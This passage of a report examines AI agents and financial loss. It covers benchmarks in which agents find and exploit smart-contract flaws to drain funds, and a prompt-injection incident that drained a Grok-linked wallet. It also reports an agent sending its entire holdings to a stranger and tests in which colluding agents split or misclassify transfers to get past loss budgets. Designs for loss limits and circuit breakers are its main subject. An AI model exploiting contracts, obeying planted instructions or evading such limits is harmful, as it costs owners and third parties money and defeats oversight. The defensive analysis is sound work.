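Running GPT-5 on all 2,849 contracts cost $3,476, which left a small net profit of $218. The agents found the flaws without any human help. Four days after they found the other flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

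Because takings depend so much on a few contracts, growth in the dollar total is a poor guide to growth in skill. Xiao and colleagues report that takings from recent attacks doubled about every 1.3 months over the previous year, rising from $5,000 to $4.6 million. Takings grew 920-fold, while the success rate grew 28-fold, from 2% to 56%. Some of the difference comes from models succeeding on the two richest contracts for the first time. The success rate is a steadier measure, but the dollar total is more useful for estimating how much money is at risk.

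Real losses are also concentrated in a few cases. *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (2026) lists 135 incidents from the first half of 2026, totaling $939.86 million in losses. The median loss was $413,000, but the attacks on KelpDAO and Drift together made up 61% of the total. SCONE-bench excludes attacks that relied on stolen keys or social engineering, so its results are weak evidence about some of the largest losses.

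The $4.6 million depends on what those 19 contracts held at the time, so an auditor shouldn't use it as a forecast for a particular company. The success rate is a better guide to whether a model might find a flaw.

### EVMbench and its critics

A second benchmark, EVMbench, reduces the effect of contracts that hold a lot of money. OpenAI built it with the investment firm Paradigm and released it in February 2026 (*Introducing EVMbench*, 2026). It uses 117 serious flaws from 40 code audits, most of them public contests in which independent auditors compete to find problems. Agents have to find flaws, repair them or use them to drain money on a private blockchain.

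GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on the draining task, while GPT-5, released about six months earlier, scored 33.3%. Yukseloglu (2026), writing for Paradigm in *EVMbench*, reports that the best models could exploit less than 20% of such flaws when the project began.

Peng, Wu and Zhou explain in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) that the draining task covers 24 flaws, each worth one point. An agent that takes part of the money gets part of the point. Draining a contract that holds $1,000 counts as much as draining one that holds $1 million, so two rich contracts cannot dominate the score as they do in SCONE-bench. But the score does not measure how much money is at risk.

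The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) objected that the flaws in EVMbench come mostly from audits in 2024 and 2025, whose reports were public before several of the tested models finished training. Those models may have remembered a flaw instead of discovering it. EVMbench turns off web access during the test, but this cannot remove what a model has already learned.

OpenZeppelin also found at least four supposedly serious flaws that could not be exploited. Its researchers had checked only the most recent audits, so there may be more. An agent that correctly didn't report one of these would lose credit. This problem probably affects the draining scores less, because a program checks whether money moved, and Yukseloglu reports that every task comes with a working solution. The benchmark originally had 120 flaws and a top draining score of 72.2%, both slightly higher than the figures OpenAI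 now gives.

Peng and colleagues repeated the EVMbench tests with more models and settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best score for draining funds, at 61.1%. GPT-5.3-Codex, which had led OpenAI's results, scored between 41.4% and 49.7% depending on how much reasoning the researchers allowed it, and more reasoning didn't always help. Those scores are more than 20 points lower than OpenAI's result for the same model on the same tasks, so a small difference between two models on EVMbench means little.

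The researchers also assembled 22 real attacks that took place after mid-February 2026, so none of the models could have learned about them in training. The best agent identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases they could grade. But none of the five agents they asked to carry out attacks made a profit in any of 110 attempts across the 22 contracts.

### Why the results on recent attacks differ

Opus 4.5 succeeded on 13 of 20 recent contracts in SCONE-bench, while newer models failed on all 22 in a later test by Peng and colleagues. These results seem to contradict each other, but the two tests gave the agents different amounts of help.

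| | SCONE-bench | Peng and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Recent contracts | Attacked after the model's knowledge cutoff | Attacked after all the models' release |
| Time per attempt | 60 minutes | Six hours |
| Starting funds | A million units of the blockchain's currency | Agents had to prepare the tokens they needed |
| Information | Balances and details of exchanges supplied | Agents had to look up the blockchain's current state |
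| Attempts | Up to eight | Apparently one |

The agents in the later test had more time but less of almost everything else. Peng and colleagues report that the agents spent most of that time reading code and looking up data, and that some gave up after repeated failures. In EVMbench, hints from people raised an agent's draining score from 65.2% to 95.7%, which shows how much information matters. The two tests also used different contracts, and some in the later test may have been harder.

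A success in a realistic simulation shows that a model can take the money under those conditions, but a model that fails might still succeed with better software, more attempts or a little human help. The 110 failures are therefore weak evidence that a contract is safe, even from the models tested. Those models were all released by 19 February 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones.

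The disagreement matters less to an auditor looking for the worst case. Someone setting up an agent today may not know which model it will run on next year, so a flaw that no current model can find is already part of the agent's potential for harm. Skill tests are more useful for deciding how urgently to search for such flaws and for showing which ones auditors are likely to have missed.

The testers also have commercial interests. OpenAI and Anthropic sell the models they tested. OpenZeppelin sells security audits and is developing its own AI tools for them. Two of the three researchers behind the repeated EVMbench tests have links to BlockSec, another security firm. But the draining tests measure whether the agent's balance rises, which leaves less room for judgement than scoring a written audit report.

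### Money lost from agents' wallets

Agents with cryptocurrency wallets have already lost money. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes one such agent, Lobstar Wilde. A stranger asked it for 4 SOL (the Solana blockchain's currency), worth about $320. The agent instead sent the stranger all of its roughly 52 million tokens, which its operator valued at about $450,000.

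This transfer was reportedly an error and did not depend on a flaw in a smart contract. The agent lost about 1,400 times what the stranger had asked for because it had permission to send everything it held. Checking its wallet balance and spending permissions would have revealed this risk, but testing its skill at exploiting contracts would not have.

In May 2026 an outsider obtained 3 billion DRB tokens from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. Bankrbot, a trading bot run by the service Bankr, made the transfer. Accounts agree on the number of tokens but differ on their value. The insurance paper puts it at about $150,000, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* at about $200,000. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, gives a range between the two.

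These figures value the tokens at a market price. Selling 3 billion of them at once could have pushed the price down, so the attacker might have received less. SCONE-bench avoids this by counting only how much of the blockchain's main currency an agent holds at the end, after it has sold any other tokens it took.

A Bankr developer quoted in CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* said that Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every account on the social network X that interacts with it. Whoever controls the X account controls the wallet. So Grok could have gained access to money without anyone at xAI deciding that it should, and an auditor who checked only the permissions xAI had granted could have missed the wallet.

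The developer also reported that 80% of the money had been returned. If the rest never came back, the loss would be between $30,000 and $40,000. According to CryptoSlate, the recovery depended on people coordinating afterward, because no limit had stopped the transfer.

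## Limits placed on losses instead of on tools

The bot that sent 3 billion tokens from Grok's wallet had no limit on how much it could move. A limit on losses applies whichever tool an agent uses, and whether the loss comes from an attacker, a bug or the model's own bad judgement. US brokers have had to place similar limits on electronic trading since 2011. One of them, Knight Capital, failed to do so properly and lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of trading.

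### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traces the loss to this router in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on only seven of the router's eight servers. The eighth still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once turned this function on. When customers' orders arrived with that setting on 1 August, the eighth server ran the old function. A counter of shares traded should have stopped the function once each order was filled, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function. In 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders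 into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back.

Each trade was an ordinary purchase or sale of a listed share, so someone checking the orders one at a time would have found little to object to. Knight had a control that kept the price of each order within 9.5% of the market price, but it did not apply to the 212 orders and could not have detected that the router had already filled them.

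Knight also had a limit on the outcome, a $2 million position limit on the account that received the unwanted trades, but no software connected that limit to the router. Knight relied on staff to watch a monitoring program that did not show the limits, raised no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. At the positions' average growth of about $2.5 million a second, the account would have passed its limit in the first second. Staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which started the old function there too.

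Knight lost about 7% of the value of the unwanted positions. If the router had stopped at $2 million in positions, the same percentage loss would have been about $140,000.

The market access rule, Rule 15c3-5 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders before they reach it. The broker must reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset total. It must also reject apparent duplicates and orders with an abnormal price or size. These checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot loosen them.

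SEC staff explain in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that the rule covers orders from people and programs alike. It therefore already covers an AI agent that trades US shares through a broker. Brokers choose their own thresholds but should be prepared to show how each one meaningfully limits their exposure. A broker with separate control systems has to coordinate them. But the rule is meant to limit the broker's exposure, so a threshold that is safe for the broker could still let an agent lose all its owner's savings.

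The rule was in force when Knight's router failed, and Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under it. The SEC (2013) criticized Knight's review of its controls, which had mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked as intended. The review had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. An auditor who checks an agent's safeguards one by one could make the same mistake.

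### Limits on what one order can lose

Wang and Saxena, who graded the options-trading systems described earlier, want brokers to apply the market access rule's checks to orders from AI agents. They also propose three controls for options, where a small order can lead to a very large loss.

- **Defined-risk structures.** The agent may place only orders with a finite maximum loss, such as selling the $100 put and buying the $95 put together. Selling an option with no backing would require an approval that no tool call can grant. The broker would treat the agent as a separate customer, with permissions that could be narrower than its owner's.
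- **A maximum loss computed before entry.** The broker works out the most the order could lose by the time the options expire, and rejects the order if that exceeds the account's cap. The calculation is exact because an option's value at expiry follows a fixed formula. Four of the 22 systems that can place orders do this.
- **A limit enforced outside the model.** Ordinary code, which the model cannot change, caps something such as the size of an order or the day's spending. Ten of the 22 systems do this, including three of the eight broker interfaces but only one of the seven more popular open-source projects.

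Four of the 13 systems that can reach unbounded loss already limit order size, but this does not cap the loss on an uncovered call.

The broker can apply all of these controls without detecting an attack. An attacker might persuade an agent to drop the $95 put by truthfully pointing out that it reduces the profit. A filter that looks for false statements or hidden instructions would find neither. But without that put, the worst loss rises from $400 to $9,900, which the broker can calculate from the order alone.

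Wang and Saxena would also have the broker calculate the worst loss for each leg separately, in case only one goes through. Applied strictly, this check would block even the safe combination in an account with a $1,000 cap, because the $100 put alone could lose almost $9,900. One of the systems in their study avoids the problem by sending both legs as a single order, so the risky leg can't go through alone. The broker would still have to check later orders, because an agent could close the protective leg first.

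A cap on each order also leaves the total open, because an agent can place many orders and a company can have many agents.

### A shared budget for losses that cannot be undone

In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) propose a running account of possible losses that all of a company's agents share. In their example, a company has 50 purchasing agents, each responsible for one product line and allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. The company is willing to risk $250,000 in a trading day, and on ordinary days it stays well within that. Then an alert reports that a supplier's prices are rising, and every agent sensibly decides to buy immediately. If each places one $50,000 order, the company has committed $2.5 million without any agent breaking a rule.

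The company would lose only part of the $2.5 million, since it could cancel some orders or return some goods. The budget therefore counts only residual loss, the part that remains after refunds and recovery. In the simulation, the company loses an average of 25% of an order's value. Each order counts against the budget at 52% of its value, a more cautious figure that the actual loss exceeds only 5% of the time.

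Suppose an agent proposes an order for $50,000. The software that runs the agents handles it in five steps:

1. It identifies the type of action from the tool and the service the tool calls, ignoring any label the agent supplies. It treats an action it does not recognize as the most expensive type that could match.
2. It prices the order at 0.52 × $50,000 = $26,000.
3. It adds this charge to the amounts already reserved or spent in three accounts, which belong to the agent, the workflow it is part of and the whole company. If any of the three would exceed its limit, it refuses the order.
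4. Otherwise, it reserves $26,000 in all three accounts at once, so two agents cannot both claim the last of the budget.
5. Once the order goes through, it confirms the charge. If the order fails or the company successfully reverses it, the software releases the reservation.

The condition for each account, with limit B, is

reserved + spent + new charge ≤ B.

Nine orders of $50,000 use up $234,000 of the company's budget. A tenth would bring the total to $260,000, so the software blocks it. Together, the nine orders are worth $450,000 and would lose $112,500 on average. If the budget had counted each order at its full price, it would have allowed only five.

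Mohammadi and Bindschaedler compared this budget with checks on individual orders in 300 simulated runs. The checks capped the size of each order and how often each agent could buy. Each run included a burst in which agents became 100 times as likely to propose an order. The checks approved every purchase, and the company's losses exceeded its limit in all 300 runs, whereas the budget kept losses within the limit every time.

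| Number of agents | Average loss with checks on each order | Average loss with the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within the limit | About 0.48 times the limit |
| 50 | 2.4 times the limit | About 0.48 times the limit |
| 200 | 9.7 times the limit | About 0.48 times the limit |
| 1,000 | 48 times the limit | About 0.48 times the limit |

The last row looks worse than it is because the limit stayed at $250,000 while the increase from 50 agents to 1,000 made the total loss 20 times as large. A company with a thousand purchasing agents would probably accept a higher limit. The figure for 50 agents is more informative, though it also depends on numbers the researchers chose.

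The simulation assumes that agents act together, and there is some evidence that they do. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analyzed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. In one benchmark, agents working on different tasks came across the same planted instruction, and on average 84% of them then took the same external action. Fifty agents that read the same forged email are therefore much closer to one risk than to 50 independent ones.

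An attacker can also split a large transfer into many small ones. In another test, colluding agents split a $1.5 million transfer this way, and the checks on individual actions let all of it through. The budget let through $459,000 no matter how finely they split the transfer, because the money at risk counts against the budget, not the number of actions. Limiting each agent to 5% of the budget reduced that amount to $200,000.

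### What the budget costs and how it can fail

The budget allowed only 14% of the orders proposed during the burst. Some of the refused orders would have been good purchases, since buying before a price rise saves money. All routine orders before the burst went through, but those after it had to wait until the budget was renewed.

An attacker could use up a shared budget to stop everyone else from working. Giving each workflow its own smaller budget helps. When one workflow misbehaved, another completed only 48% of its normal work under a shared budget, but 89% when the software capped the misbehaving workflow at 60% of the total. A company can also let a person approve a limited number of extra orders, which the software records separately. This restored 93% of the traffic after a burst and added $75,000 of risk. Doubling the budget admitted more orders but led to losses above the company's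 limit in up to a third of the runs.

The more serious weakness is that the software can limit only the total of the charges, so it depends on those charges being correct. When they were half what they should have been, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs, and the accounts showed no sign of it. Charges that are too high are safer, but at four times the correct level, agents could complete only 5% of the purchases they proposed, by value. A company would soon notice that. In another test, colluding agents got nonrefundable transfers classed as refundable, and losses exceeded the limit in 77% of runs.

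A charge that is accurate for one order can also be too low when many agents buy the same goods, because the supplier may refuse to take them back. If the company then recovers only 25% of each order's value instead of 75%, the nine orders lose $337,500, but the accounts show charges of only $234,000. In the simulation, a fall in recovery of this size pushed losses over the limit in 59% of runs. Raising the charges during the burst helped only if the software reacted almost immediately. With a delay of a tenth of the burst's length, losses still exceeded the limit in 39% of runs, and with a delay of a fifth, the higher charges made no difference.

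The budget as tested therefore limits a cautious estimate of the loss, not the harm potential. If the company recovered nothing from the nine orders, it would lose the full $450,000. To guarantee a limit of $250,000, it would have to count each order against the budget at full price and accept only five. Even that fails for trades such as an uncovered call, where the loss can exceed the price of the order.

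The study tested the budget only in simulations, not on working agents. The simulations did not include refunds to the budget, so a real system might admit more orders.

### Ceilings for agents that delegate

An agent can give part of its task to another agent, which may delegate further. If each agent passes on all its permissions, an attacker who takes over the last agent can do as much damage as one who takes over the first. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) proposes ceilings that cannot rise when an agent delegates.

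When a task begins, software outside the model sets six ceilings. They cover how many times agents may delegate, the total blast radius of their actions, the number of irreversible actions, the sensitivity of the data, combinations across different areas of the business, and computing cost. To measure blast radius, the company gives each resource three ratings from 0 to 1 and combines them:

score = 0.4 × reach + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity.

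Sending an email to an outsider, for example, is rated 0.7, 1.0 and 0.5, which gives a score of 0.78. A customer's personal record scores 0.72, a shared team document 0.40 and a calendar entry 0.14.

Suppose the first agent has a ceiling of 1.0 and has used none of it. By default, each delegation lowers the ceiling by 30%, so the second agent has 0.7 and the third has 0.49. The second agent cannot email outsiders, and the third cannot open a customer's record. The third agent can edit the team document once, but that leaves it with 0.09, too little even to change the calendar.

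Muruaga proves that the resources an agent can reach never increase along such a chain. The proof relies on two rules. An agent can pass on only resources it may use itself, and it must pass on a record of how much of the budget the chain has used.

The proof covers only a single chain. If the first agent delegated to five others, each with a ceiling of 0.7, they could use a total of 3.5 unless they shared one account, as in Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's design. Each resource also has the same score regardless of the amount involved, so paying $5 from a bank account uses as much of the ceiling as paying $50,000. A company would therefore need a separate limit on money.

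The direct evidence for the ceilings is limited. Muruaga tested them and the design's other checks in 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight delegations, and all 99 had the expected result. This shows that the code implements its rules as intended, but not that those rules would prevent much harm in a real company.

The more impressive results come from another part of the design, which forbids certain combinations of actions within a session. It blocked all 544 data-theft cases in one benchmark. When Muruaga removed one forbidden pair from the list, 39.9% of those cases succeeded. In the same benchmark, 60.4% of attacks aimed at direct harm still succeeded, because a single permitted action was enough. An attacker can also avoid the combination rules by splitting an attack across two sessions.

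The whole design reduced the share of tasks that agents completed by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve some of the blocked actions.

### Invariants in decentralized finance

After the Balancer attack, Trail of Bits advised developers to write down properties called invariants. A smart contract can check an invariant during every transaction and cancel any transaction that breaks it. bZx's solvency check was meant to work this way, but its code failed to invoke the check properly.

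*Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals* (2026) tests invariants against 28 past attacks on Ethereum. For each attack, a person wrote one invariant that should have prevented it. All 28 attacks failed when the researchers replayed them with the invariants in place. The researchers also reran each contract's past transactions to check the invariant against ordinary use.

The people who wrote these invariants already knew how each attack worked, and three automated tools found only two of the 28 between them. So a single rule could have stopped each attack, but the developers might not have thought of it beforehand. However, *Demystifying Invariant Effectiveness for Securing Smart Contracts* (2024) reports that invariants inferred by software were very effective against past attacks, although experienced attackers could get around some of them. Using several together stopped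 more attacks and raised fewer false alarms than using one.

A company can rarely cancel an agent's actions the way a blockchain cancels a transaction. It cannot recall an email, and a bank may be unable to reverse a payment, so the check has to come before the agent acts. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) describes a system that does this for smart contracts. Developers specify states that must never occur, such as a healthy loan becoming eligible for a forced sale of its collateral within one transaction. The operator that puts transactions in order simulates each one and drops any that would produce such a state. The blockchain network Linea adopted this system in January 2026.

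Before each payment, the software around an accounts agent could similarly check that someone other than the agent had added the supplier. That would stop the supplier fraud whichever tools the agent used. But this approach requires reliably predicting what an action will do, and no program can simulate how a clerk will respond to an email.

### Why circuit breakers act late

A circuit breaker halts activity after something has gone wrong. Stock markets introduced them after the crash of 1987. According to *ASAS-BridgeAMM* (2026), US markets now stop trading when an index falls by 7%, 13% or 20% in a day. The halt gives traders time to think, but it does not prevent the initial 7% fall.

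Suppose a breaker trips when losses reach T, losses grow at rate g, and it takes time d to notice them and stop everything. The final loss is then about T + g × d, plus any losses from actions already taken that have not yet appeared. Lowering T does little if the delay is long or losses grow quickly. If Knight's staff had stopped the router one minute after trading began, the router would have built up positions of about $150 million at its average rate.

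Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested a breaker that stopped all the purchasing agents once losses reached the company's limit. With no delay, losses ended at 1.03 times the limit because the purchase that tripped the breaker had already gone through. With a delay as long as the burst, losses reached 2.2 times the limit, close to the 2.4 times reached with only the checks on each order. The budget avoids this overshoot because it counts each possible loss before the agent acts.

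Emergency pauses in decentralized finance (DeFi) have often been far too slow. *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on DeFi services, found that 87 of 183 victims could pause. Only 51 of them did so within 48 hours, and only one within the first hour. Even an instant response would not have saved bZx from the attack of 18 February 2020, which took place within a single transaction.

Elem and Talmon examined 705 attacks and found that how long they took to contain varied with who had the power to intervene. They argue that a few people with keys can act quickly, while a vote of all members may take too long. But those keys give an attacker another target, and users have to trust whoever holds them. Limiting the response to particular accounts or functions may reduce these risks. In their data, freezing only those parts contained attacks at least as well as halting a whole service or network,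 and was slightly faster in the typical case.

### Withdrawal limits that buy time

A breaker works much better if money can leave only slowly. Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand (2026), in *Lessons Not Learned*, studied 72 attacks on bridges between blockchains. They consider a bridge with a withdrawal allowance that starts at C and refills at a rate r. If the bridge holds V, and its operators take time d to stop all withdrawals, then

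loss ≤ the smaller of V and C + r × d.

If a withdrawal limit starts with an allowance of $1 million and refills at $1 million a day, and an emergency stop takes effect after one hour, an attacker can take at most about $1.04 million. Ahmadvand and colleagues calculate that this would have been the loss at KelpDAO, where the attacker took $292 million. They estimate that withdrawal limits and emergency stops would have cut losses across all 72 attacks from $3.52 billion to $123 million. Adding the safeguards they recommend for keys and configuration would have reduced the total to $33 million.

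These hypothetical calculations assume that attackers would have done the same things against a better-protected bridge, but some might have stolen smaller amounts for longer without being noticed. It is also optimistic to assume that operators would stop withdrawals within an hour, since the services in the 2022 survey rarely did. But even if the operators took 48 hours, the maximum loss in the example would rise only to $3 million.

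The bound fails if money can leave by a route the limit does not cover, or if the attacker can raise the limit. Attackers often begin by changing who controls a bridge. In four of the seven attacks for which Ahmadvand and colleagues know the timing, the theft followed such a change within an hour, too soon for an alert to help much. They recommend a compulsory delay before any such change takes effect, so operators have time to stop withdrawals.

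Withdrawal limits also inconvenience honest users. A customer who wanted to move $20 million through the bridge in the example would need 19 days and use up everyone else's allowance. A company faces the same trade-off with an agent that pays suppliers. If the accounts agent had an allowance of $10,000 that refilled at $10,000 a day, and nobody checked on it over a three-day weekend, it could pay out at most $40,000 of the $400,000 in the account. It also couldn't pay a legitimate $50,000 bill until someone raised the limit.
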